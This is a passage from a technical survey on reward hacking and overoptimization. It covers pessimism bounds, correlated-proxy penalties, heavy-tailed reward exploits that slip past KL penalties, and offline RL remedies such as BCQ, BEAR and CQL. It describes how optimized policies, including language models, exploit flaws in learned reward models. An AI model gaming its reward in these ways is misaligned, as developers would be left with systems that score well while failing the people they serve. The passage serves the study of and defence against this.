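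Earlier theory generally required the log to cover every state and action, or the density ratio to be bounded everywhere. Jin and colleagues point out that real datasets often fail these requirements. Their theorem requires only that the logged outcomes come from the environment in which the policy will act, and people may have chosen the logged actions in any way, even adversarially. How large the loss can be still depends on how well the log covers the best policy. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features and the log covers the best policy well, they show that the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of logged attempts. No other algorithm can do better, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

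### Pessimism with preference data

Comparisons reveal only differences between responses, so coverage for a reward model depends on how the compared responses differ, rather than on which responses appear in the data. Suppose the relevant features of an answer are its length and its correctness, and labellers only compared answers of equal length. The data then shows how much correctness matters but not how much length matters, however many long answers it contains.

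Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) developed a pessimistic method for this kind of data in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a language model would come from the network with its last layer removed, and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The method first finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable, as developers normally do. It then scores each policy by its value under the least favourable weights consistent with the data, and selects the policy with the highest score.

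With n comparisons and d features, the loss is at most roughly √(d/n) times two factors. One factor measures how well the differences between compared answers cover the features of the best policy. A feature that every answer shares would make this factor needlessly large, because no comparison varies that feature, even though it cannot affect any choice. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by measuring features relative to a reference point, ideally the feature values most common in the data.

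The other factor is the price of learning from choices. If M is the largest possible size of a reward, it equals

$$2 + e^{M} + e^{-M}$$

This is about 5 for M = 1 and 150 for M = 5. When one answer is far better than another, people choose it almost every time, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

Zhu and colleagues also constructed a problem with four actions in which the ordinary method, fitting the weights and then choosing the action with the highest score, loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1. The loss of the pessimistic method shrinks as 1/√n. They connect this with the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. The connection is plausible but incomplete, because their theorem concerns a reward model of the right form with too little data, and a real reward model may have the wrong form.

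Both pessimism theorems calculate the penalty by assuming that the features are right, so the penalty can be much too small when they are wrong. In the text-length example, the straight line's score for a five-page text is about 20 too high. With 100 labels that each have an error with standard deviation 0.5, a penalty of three standard errors would subtract only about 2.3 from that score.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be unable to run their method directly when the reward model is a neural network, and suggest approximations from offline reinforcement learning. They also argue that their analysis justifies the penalty OpenAI used to keep InstructGPT's policy close to its starting model. That penalty is truly pessimistic only if it is large wherever the reward model's error is large. This is more likely if the starting model wrote the labelled responses, but it isn't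 certain even then.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits, but not to be accurate anywhere. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true objective is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally, but the optimized cars block the on-ramps to keep motorway traffic moving freely, which leaves the drivers on the ramps stuck.

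The cleaning robot can also hack its reward in this sense if it starts from a better policy than before. The true reward is 3 for sweeping, 2 for polishing and 0 for waiting, while the proxy reward is 2 for sweeping, 3 for polishing and 0 for waiting. Suppose the robot's base policy is to sweep 90% of the time, polish 5% and wait 5%. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward under this policy is 0.71.

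| Policy | Sweeping | Polishing | Waiting | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.95 | 2.80 |
| Maximizes the proxy | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Maximizes the proxy minus Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty | 91% | 9% | 0% | 2.09 | 2.91 |

The penalty comes from a lower bound on the true reward. Let r be the correlation under the base policy. Let G be a policy's improvement over the base policy in true reward and G̃ its improvement in the proxy, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

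$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

A short proof again uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Under the base policy, the standardized proxy equals r times the standardized true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The rest of the improvement in the proxy must come from the true reward.

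To maximize this lower bound, the developer maximizes the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The penalty's weight is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The factor √(1 − r²) is 0.87 for r = 0.5, 0.44 for r = 0.9 and 0.14 for r = 0.99, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. If the lower bound is above zero, the true reward has definitely improved, but there may be no policy that achieves this.

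Laidlaw and colleagues call the resemblance between their problem and offline reinforcement learning superficial, because offline learning lacks data while their proxy is wrong. The cleaning robot fits their description, since it has all the data it needs. The penalty still helps, because it keeps the robot near a policy that was already good. But it doesn't lead the robot to the best policy, sweeping all the time, because the proxy still rewards polishing more.

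Their divergence compares occupancy measures, so it accounts for the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. Developers of language models usually penalize only the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions. On a long task, small differences in action can build up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy rewards lower spending on insulin, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like theirs in general.

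They tested four kinds of penalty on five tasks. Besides traffic and glucose, the tasks were setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, watering tomatoes in a small grid world, and optimizing a language model against a small reward model, with a larger one supplying the gold reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

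| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | n/a | n/a |

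Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. On glucose, occupancy penalties did much better than action penalties and came close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. On the pandemic task, they improved only slightly on the base policy, although training on the true reward reached −2.65.

The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Chi-squared was clearly better only on the tomato task. On the language model task it led by 0.13, but the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27. That task has no separate occupancy penalty, because a whole response is a single action, which makes the two kinds of penalty the same. All the results are somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best penalty weight required knowing the true reward.

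Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper bound by considering every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. For each policy they find the worst of these rewards, and they then look for the policy that does best in its own worst case. In the notation above, the result is

$$G \;\ge\; r\,\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}$$

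For the robot in the last row of the first table, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees a true reward of at least 2.88, and the new bound guarantees at least 2.91, which is the actual value. The two bounds always become positive at the same point, so they guarantee an improvement over the reference policy for the same set of policies. The new bound gives a tighter estimate of how large that improvement is.

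In experiments on the same five tasks, the max-min method had the best worst-case return, and its true reward was competitive with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. This is only modest evidence, since the max-min method optimizes worst-case return. The method also needs a value for r. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and picked the one with the best worst-case return in each task. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. They say nobody has a principled way to choose r.

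The same experiments exposed a weakness in how both methods measure distance. Neither can calculate the density ratio of two occupancy measures, so they train a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and infer the ratio from its output. Laidlaw and colleagues' original implementation trained the discriminator too little, and the optimized policy still visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never reached. Longer training reduced these visits considerably. On the pandemic and glucose tasks the discriminator found no unvisited pairs for any policy, but it may have missed some.

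### When a KL penalty guarantees nothing

All the bounds above use the density ratio or its square. A KL penalty uses the ratio's logarithm, and Kwa and colleagues prove that this can be too weak. If the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

Suppose that a response scores above t with probability 1/t³ for large t. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that otherwise copies the starting model but produces such a score once in every 1,000 responses raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. A policy that instead produces scores above a million once in every 100,000 responses raises the average by at least as much, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward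 model and true quality is light-tailed, the average true quality ends up no better than the starting model's.

If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

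A chi-squared penalty would detect both policies in the example, whose chi-squared divergences are about a million and a hundred million. The policy with the lower KL divergence has the higher chi-squared divergence. More generally, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that a gain of 10 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 100 divided by the variance of the scores. This bound gives no protection if the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite.

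The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that the score and the divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary KL penalty. They are more concerned about the common practice of holding the KL divergence at a fixed target. Under that constraint, a policy can raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, and can offset the divergence they add by giving up quality elsewhere.

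Because ordinary sampling misses very rare responses, Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring text by repeatedly changing tokens to raise the score from Starling 7B-alpha. The best text they found scored only 2.24 and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the starting model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would raise its average score by less than 0.03. Best-of-n has the same divergence when n is above a million. This is good evidence that the exploit was not worth using for that model, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it cannot rule out a better one.

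Developers can prevent the problem by capping the reward, but a cap can cause other errors when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with financial returns. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for very large losses or gains.

### Limiting capability under a fixed objective

The penalties above hold a policy near a base policy so that the proxy remains informative. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a similar recommendation from a much more pessimistic model, in which the objective depends only on outcomes and the agent knows its environment perfectly. Its result that a safe proxy needs an astronomical amount of information about the true reward comes from this inequality:

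$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, v_0\big)$$

V† is the safety threshold, and v₀ is slightly above the value that results from optimizing a reward unrelated to human preferences. The KL divergence is between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities V† and v₀. The quantity p is the highest average probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about any one outcome. If V† is 0.5, v₀ is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 billion bits about the true reward. The bound divides by p because the best outcome in one environment may be impossible in another, so the agent needs contingency plans.

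The theorem assumes that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is far from how reward models work. An extended version lets groups of outcomes share a reward, but the groups must still be unrelated. The paper argues that the requirement would remain impractical, because an agent maintaining software would still face a huge number of different situations.

The paper's other theorem shows that a sufficiently constrained agent can beat the status quo. It assumes the agent maximizes the proxy minus the KL divergence from a safe starting policy, a constraint much like the usual one for language models. The theorem does not specify how strongly the agent should optimize, and it does not apply to every proxy a developer might have. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is more useful for choosing a penalty because it gives the penalty's weight once r is known.

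*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) separates catastrophes from ordinary failures using two reference values. The first is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The second, usually much lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase scores just below the first value, while a catastrophe scores much of the way down to the second. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, knocking over the vase would be enough to count as reward hacking if the base policy would have left it standing. A guarantee against reward hacking therefore also rules out catastrophe, as long as the base policy is no worse than deploying nothing.

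### Which assumptions a developer can check

| Guarantee | Main assumption | What a developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio bound | The data covers the new policy, and scores on the data are accurate | The ratio, if a known model wrote the data; the accuracy, with trustworthy labels |
| Quantilizer | The base distribution rarely does harm | The rate of recognized harms, by sampling |
| Pessimism | The penalty exceeds the error on every response | Only violations on responses that people label |
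| Correlated proxy | The correlation under the base policy is known | An estimate from labelled responses |
| KL penalty | Quality and error are light-tailed and independent | The tail of the scores, as far as sampling reaches |

Density ratios are easier to compute for language models than for robots. A developer can calculate the exact probability a language model assigns to any response, and so can compare the new policy with the starting model directly. This comparison is useful if the starting model wrote the labelled responses. If the data came from human operators or mixed sources, those exact probabilities aren't available, so the ratio is itself a learned estimate.

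A quantilizer needs a low rate of harm, which takes many samples to confirm. To be 95% sure that a harm occurs in fewer than one response out of 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 responses with no cases of it, and a reliable way to recognize the harm. The theorem also covers harms that nobody has thought of, but no one can measure their rate.

A developer can use labels to find responses where the penalty is smaller than the error, but no finite set of labels can confirm that the penalty exceeds the error on every response. The most informative labels are for the optimized policy's own responses. If the penalty does exceed the error everywhere, the average penalized score is a lower bound on the policy's true reward, and the developer can calculate it without knowing the best policy. Experiments are needed to test how well real uncertainty estimates meet this condition.

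The developer can estimate the correlation r by collecting trustworthy scores for some of the base policy's responses, but the estimate can be badly wrong because r depends heavily on rare responses. With the one-in-1,000 flaw from the quantilizer example, the true correlation between score and quality is 0.30. A sample of 200 responses has an 82% chance of containing no flawed response, in which case the sample correlation would be exactly 1. The formula would then set the weight on the penalty to zero, and the developer would optimize straight towards the flaw.

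## Experiments on offline control and learned design models

Offline control is a good place to test these ideas because its standard tasks run in simulators. A researcher can train a policy without the simulator, then run the policy in it to measure the true return. The critic's error is the difference between its prediction and this return. Developers of language models have no equally exact way to measure what people want.

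### Three datasets from a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues worked mainly with Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, which earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. They used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm that trains a critic together with a policy network, which is trained to output the actions with the highest critic values. They first ran DDPG in the simulator to collect data, then trained a new DDPG agent from random parameters on that data alone.

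| Dataset | How they made it | How the offline agent did | Its value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | One agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise on its actions, and they kept every step | Worse than the agent that made the data | Highly unstable |
| Concurrent | Two agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same log, but only one of them acted | Worse than the acting agent in every trial | Diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable |
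| Imitation | A fully trained agent acted as an expert for a million steps | Failed to learn | Diverged rapidly |

In the concurrent experiment, both agents trained with the same algorithm on the same data, and differed only in their random starting parameters and in which one controlled the robot. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that the acting agent could correct its overestimates by collecting new data. But the other agent's overrated actions entered the data only if the acting agent happened to choose them too.

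The imitation dataset contained the best behaviour of the three, and an agent that copied it would have done well. But the offline agent soon began to take actions the expert never took, because its critic overrated them. An expert's data contains no mistakes, so nothing in it lowers the critic's estimates for bad actions.

Poor data can be safer for this reason. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on only 5,000 steps of random actions in two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm. It learned both, because random actions cover most of what can happen in problems this small. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern on larger tasks, where an unmodified learner often did well on random data and failed on near-optimal data.

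They also trained an algorithm similar to DDPG on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The algorithm's true returns were negative while its critic predicted very large positive ones, and adding more expert data did not close the gap. Overfitting normally shrinks as the dataset grows, but this error persisted because more expert data still contains no examples of the actions that the critic overestimates.

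### Choosing among familiar actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. A generative model, trained to imitate the logged actions, proposes n candidate actions for the current state.
2. A small network adjusts each candidate by at most Φ, in whichever direction the critic prefers.
3. The policy takes the candidate that the critic rates highest.

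Without the adjustment, BCQ's action selection is best-of-n with a critic as the proxy. If n is 1 and Φ is 0, BCQ imitates the data. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, which considers every action. BCQ also trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower of their two estimates when it computes targets. If the critics value an action at 0.9 and 1.4 and the lower estimate has a weight of 0.75, the target uses 1.025.

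BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that produced the data on all three Hopper datasets and on a fourth that Fujimoto and colleagues designed to be difficult. The fourth dataset contained 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. Imitation did badly on this dataset because it copied the expert's mistakes. DDPG also did badly, but BCQ performed much better than the noisy expert. On clean expert data, imitation was the best method.

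Varying Φ, which limits how far BCQ's policy can move from logged actions, gives the most direct evidence that distance from the data causes the failure. With the same critic and the same expert dataset, increasing Φ lowered BCQ's returns and made its value estimates less stable.

They also tried to keep the policy near the expert's actions using uncertainty alone. They trained 4 or 10 critics on different samples of the log, then trained the policy to choose actions for which the critics' value estimates differed least. The estimates became stable, but critics can give similar values to an action that is absent from all their training data, and the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ.

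### Matching support rather than density

Kumar and colleagues found that BCQ's returns often tracked those of plain imitation, which is a serious limitation when the data comes from a mediocre policy. They argued that a policy needs to avoid actions the data does not cover, but need not take the covered actions as often as the behaviour policy did. Their rule forbids any action whose probability under the behaviour policy is below a threshold ε and allows the others at any frequency. In the earlier example of ten equally common gripper directions, this rule would let the policy always push in the best one.

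Their error bound has two parts, which change in opposite directions as ε rises. A higher ε removes rarely logged actions, on which the critic is unreliable, but it may also remove the best action. They illustrated this tradeoff with a small grid world in which the logged policy mostly walked to the wrong corner and only occasionally explored. Unconstrained learning spread large errors from rarely visited squares to common ones. Estimating the value of the logged policy kept the errors small but never found the goal. An intermediate constraint performed better than either.

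The behaviour policy is usually unknown on robots, so Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), approximates the rule. It compares a few logged actions with a few of the learned policy's actions using the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is small when two sets of samples look alike. With only four or five samples, this measure depends mainly on the range the actions cover and much less on how often each occurs. BEAR also trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate when it updates the policy.

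| Source of the data | Unmodified learner | BCQ | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Often did well | Did badly | Consistently beat the data's average return |
| Partly trained policy | Far behind BEAR | Close to imitation | Best |
| Near-optimal policy | Failed | Did well | Matched the near-optimal policy |

They then replaced the maximum mean discrepancy with a limit on KL divergence. This worked well on near-optimal data but did worse on data from partly trained policies, even after careful tuning. The result matters for language models because their developers usually rely on a KL penalty, but the evidence is limited, since the comparison averaged results from only two simulated robots.

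BEAR's weak point is its approximation of support, which Kumar and colleagues justified with numerical simulations but did not prove. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) raises the same objection and reports that on some narrow datasets, where a support constraint should matter most, BEAR became numerically unstable and its critic's estimates drifted away from the returns. BEAR's policies also sometimes got worse during long training runs, and its designers had no rule for when to stop.

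### Lowering the values of unseen actions

BCQ and BEAR leave the critic's errors in place and keep the policy away from them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the critic learns instead. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

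Here π_β is the behaviour policy, and μ is a distribution that favours the actions the critic currently rates highly, much as the learned policy does. The penalty lowers the values of the actions μ favours and raises the values of the logged actions. Levine and colleagues explain that the second term, the ordinary loss, keeps the values of logged actions close to their targets, so the penalty mostly lowers the values of unseen actions.

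If the critic can give every action any value it likes, the minimum of this loss is easy to find:

$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Suppose the operators of the robot arm closed the gripper at full force one time in 100 and gently the rest of the time. The critic's target for full force is 1.4, inflated by an error at a later step, and its target for a gentle grip is 0.9. The policy now picks each grip half the time. With α = 0.02, the value of full force falls to 0.42 and the value of a gentle grip rises to 0.91, so the policy returns to the gentle grip.

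The penalty therefore depends on the same density ratio as the error bounds in the previous section. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that when μ is the policy itself, the average reduction in a state is α times the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the data. CQL may overestimate the values of some logged actions, such as the gentle grip. It is guaranteed to underestimate only the policy's average value, and only if α is large enough. Kumar and colleagues proved this for critics that store a separate value for each action, for linear critics and for some neural networks, but not for deep networks in general.

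They then checked whether the critic was pessimistic. The table shows its predicted value minus the true value on three Hopper datasets, where a good policy's true discounted return is a few hundred points.

| Hopper data | CQL | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained policy | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |
| Half-trained policy and expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 |
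| Mixture of several policies | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |

Only CQL underestimated in every case. Taking the lowest estimate from several critics is a common way to reduce overestimation, but here even 20 critics gave absurd predictions. The critics all learned from the same log by bootstrapping, so their errors grew together.

CQL also learned better policies on many of the datasets in D4RL, a public benchmark for offline learning. On its scale, 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The unmodified learner in this comparison is SAC (soft actor-critic), a widely used algorithm designed for agents that can act in their environment.

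| Dataset | SAC | Imitation | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert | 1.6 | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 5.6 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 30.5 | 2.1 | 25.5 | 35.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 53.0 | 1.3 | 24.6 | 92.5 |

CQL's advantage was largest on data from a mixture of good and bad policies. On expert data, it scored about the same as imitation for Hopper and HalfCheetah but beat imitation by 153.9 to 125.7 for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. Each score is an average of only four training runs, and the published table probably has at least one copying error, because the five competing methods have identical scores on two different Walker2d datasets.

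Outside these robots, the results were more mixed. On a simulated robotic hand with human demonstrations, CQL often scored several times higher than the other offline methods, but many scores were close to zero. Its best score for hammering a nail from human data was 4.4, compared with 1.5 for imitation. On the video game Q*bert, with 1% of the data from an ordinary training run, CQL scored 14,012, while the best alternative scored 384.

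*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL's scores fell on both HalfCheetah and Walker2d as the share of random data rose. The formula for CQL's penalty suggests why. Suppose there are ten possible actions, the expert always takes the best one, and the random policy takes each equally often. If half of the data is random, the best action makes up 55% of the data, and a policy that always takes it has a chi-squared divergence of 0.8 from the data. If 90% of the data is random, the best action makes up 19% and the divergence is 4.3. CQL's penalty on the same good policy is then five times as large, although the data still contains plenty of examples of the best action. A support constraint would avoid this problem as long as its threshold is below 19%.

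### Penalties inside a learned simulator

Another approach is to train a simulator on the log to predict the next state and reward for any action, and then train the policy inside it. The policy can practise without limit, but it will learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the robot speeds up when it leans far forward, the policy will learn to make it lean far forward.

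Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, add pessimism to this approach. Both train several neural networks to predict what happens next. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, in proportion to the uncertainty in the networks' predictions. If a familiar step and an unfamiliar one both have a predicted reward of 1, with uncertainties of 0.02 and 3, a penalty weight of 1 reduces their rewards to 0.98 and −2. The policy can still take a small risk for a large enough reward. MOReL instead ends the simulated episode with the same large negative reward whenever the networks disagree by more than a threshold, so the policy also loses everything it would have earned later.

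Both methods depend on the networks being uncertain where they are wrong, as the pessimism theorem in the previous section requires. The experiments with several critics show that this can fail. Kumar and colleagues likewise wrote that uncertainty-based methods had generally performed poorly in offline learning because they need very accurate uncertainty estimates. Such estimates may work better for a learned simulator than for a critic, because the simulator is trained on next states recorded in the log rather than on its own predictions. But its errors can still build up over many simulated steps, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction.

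### Designs that fool a learned score

The experiments so far all involve sequences of decisions, and bootstrapping causes much of the damage in them. A reward model does not bootstrap, so it matters whether optimizing a learned score fails in a similar way when there is only one decision.

In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) studied how to find a better design without running new experiments. An engineer has only a fixed set of past designs, such as protein sequences, robot bodies or superconducting materials, and their measured scores. The usual approach is to train a network to predict a design's score, then improve a design by *gradient ascent*, repeatedly changing it a little in whichever direction raises the predicted score fastest.

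When a design has many adjustable features, gradient ascent usually finds designs that the network scores highly but that are bad or impossible. Most combinations of numbers do not describe a working protein, for example, so a small step in an arbitrary direction leaves the region where the network had data. Trabucco and colleagues compare these designs to *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Attackers find adversarial examples by following the gradient of a network's output, and gradient ascent on a design does the same without anyone intending an attack.

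Their remedy, conservative objective models, adapts CQL's penalty to this setting. During training, they run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network from known designs, then add a loss term that lowers the scores of the resulting designs and raises those of the known ones. To choose a final design, they run gradient ascent from the best known design for the same number of steps, so that the search stays in the region where training has lowered the scores. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the model does not overestimate designs close to the data.

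The method was best on four of the seven tasks and beat the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall. The gain is modest but supports the idea that an optimizer can exploit a learned score without sequential decisions or bootstrapping. Of all offline learning experiments, these are the most similar to optimizing against a reward model.

The penalty works only if the network is flexible enough to fit the data accurately and still predict low values elsewhere, which the straight line from the text-length example can't do. That line learned from texts of up to one page and predicted a quality of 15.2 for a five-page text whose true quality is −5. If gradient ascent lengthens every text by two pages and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the slope of the best line falls from 3 to 0.6 and its prediction for five pages falls to 4.4, which is still far too high. Its typical error on the original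 short texts rises from 0.075 to 0.70. With a weight above 0.125, the line slopes downwards and the optimizer would make texts as short as possible, which is also wrong. A neural network can bend, but where and how much it bends depends on the weight of the penalty and the designs that the search finds during training.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) showed in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a pessimistic agent can succeed even when its value estimates are for entirely the wrong reward. The success of these remedies therefore does not by itself show that they make value estimates accurate enough to optimize. The researchers trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, including CQL, on several benchmarks. Some agents learned from the true rewards, and others learned from rewards that were all zero, drawn at random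 between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with the sign reversed.

On several datasets, the agents trained on wrong rewards did much better than the policy that produced the data, and a few beat agents trained on the true rewards. The table shows how many steps the robots stayed upright, out of a possible 1,000. ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic) is a provably pessimistic algorithm.

| Dataset and algorithm | Behaviour policy | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
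|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained, ATAC | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, half-trained, CQL | 457 | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
| Hopper, random, ATAC | 22 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Walker2d, half-trained, ATAC | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d, half-trained, CQL | 840 | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

The reversed reward mostly punishes the robot for hopping forward, so a learner that only maximized it would do best by falling over at once. Part of the explanation is pessimism, which makes leaving the data worse than anything that can happen inside it. Li and colleagues set up ATAC so that the critic's values could fall to at least twice the worst return the robot could get by staying within the data forever. The robot therefore does better by staying in familiar states, even with reversed rewards.

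The other part is a property of the data. An episode ends when the robot falls, and Li and colleagues removed the steps in which a fall occurred from the data they used with wrong rewards. The data therefore contain no later steps for a robot that is about to fall, and the only way to stay within the data for long is to keep hopping. They call the pull towards the data the "survival instinct" and the useful property of the data a "positive data bias". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the support of the data. If every policy that meets this constraint is good, the reward hardly matters. The proof covers MOPO and MOReL, although they tested neither.

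One experiment tested the algorithm from Jin and colleagues' pessimism theorem in a small grid world. The agent had to reach a key without touching lava, and any logged attempt that touched the lava ended early. The algorithm learned to reach the key with each of the three wrong rewards, while an agent that imitated the data did not.

Two features of the experiments make the results look stronger than they are. Li and colleagues tuned one or two settings for most of the algorithms, separately for each dataset and kind of reward, and chose the values with the best true score. Some information about the true reward therefore reached agents that were supposed to have none. Removing the falls from the data also improved results by itself. On the random Hopper data, ATAC with the true reward stayed upright for 79 steps when the data included falls and 567 steps when it did not, so most of the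 apparent advantage of wrong rewards on that dataset probably comes from removing the falls.

The effect also disappears when the data does not favour good behaviour. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps however badly the agent runs, and agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. On Hopper and Walker2d data from many different policies, agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents with the true reward, because only some of the ways to stay within that data were good. Li and colleagues conclude that more diverse data can hurt when the reward is unreliable. This contradicts the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible, which is sound when the reward is correct.

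Their results mean that a high score on Hopper does not show that an algorithm estimated values well, because an algorithm that ignores the reward can also get one. Fujimoto and colleagues' plots of predicted against true values, and the similar comparison for CQL, are more direct evidence of good estimates. CQL's score of 92.5 on the mixed HalfCheetah data is also better evidence than its 110.5 on the mixed Hopper data, since staying upright longer cannot explain the HalfCheetah score.

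Li and colleagues recommend that researchers also train every offline algorithm on wrong rewards, to measure how much of its success comes from the data. Their score is the best possible return divided by the difference between that return and the worst return from training on any of the three wrong rewards. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the three agents gets 80, the score is 5, and it is infinite if all three reach 100. They also warn that the bias in a dataset may conflict with what its user wants, and then even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour.

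Developers could run a similar control on language models by training one on a meaningless score, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If the model's answers remained good, the penalty and the starting model would explain much of the quality that people might otherwise credit to the reward model.

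## Experiments on overoptimizing language reward models

There is no simulator of human judgement, and measuring overoptimization with real people would take a huge number of labels because the differences between policies are small and each curve needs many points. Gao and colleagues therefore used the gold-reward design, in which a large reward model replaces the human judges, and later researchers have done the same.

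### A large reward model in place of people

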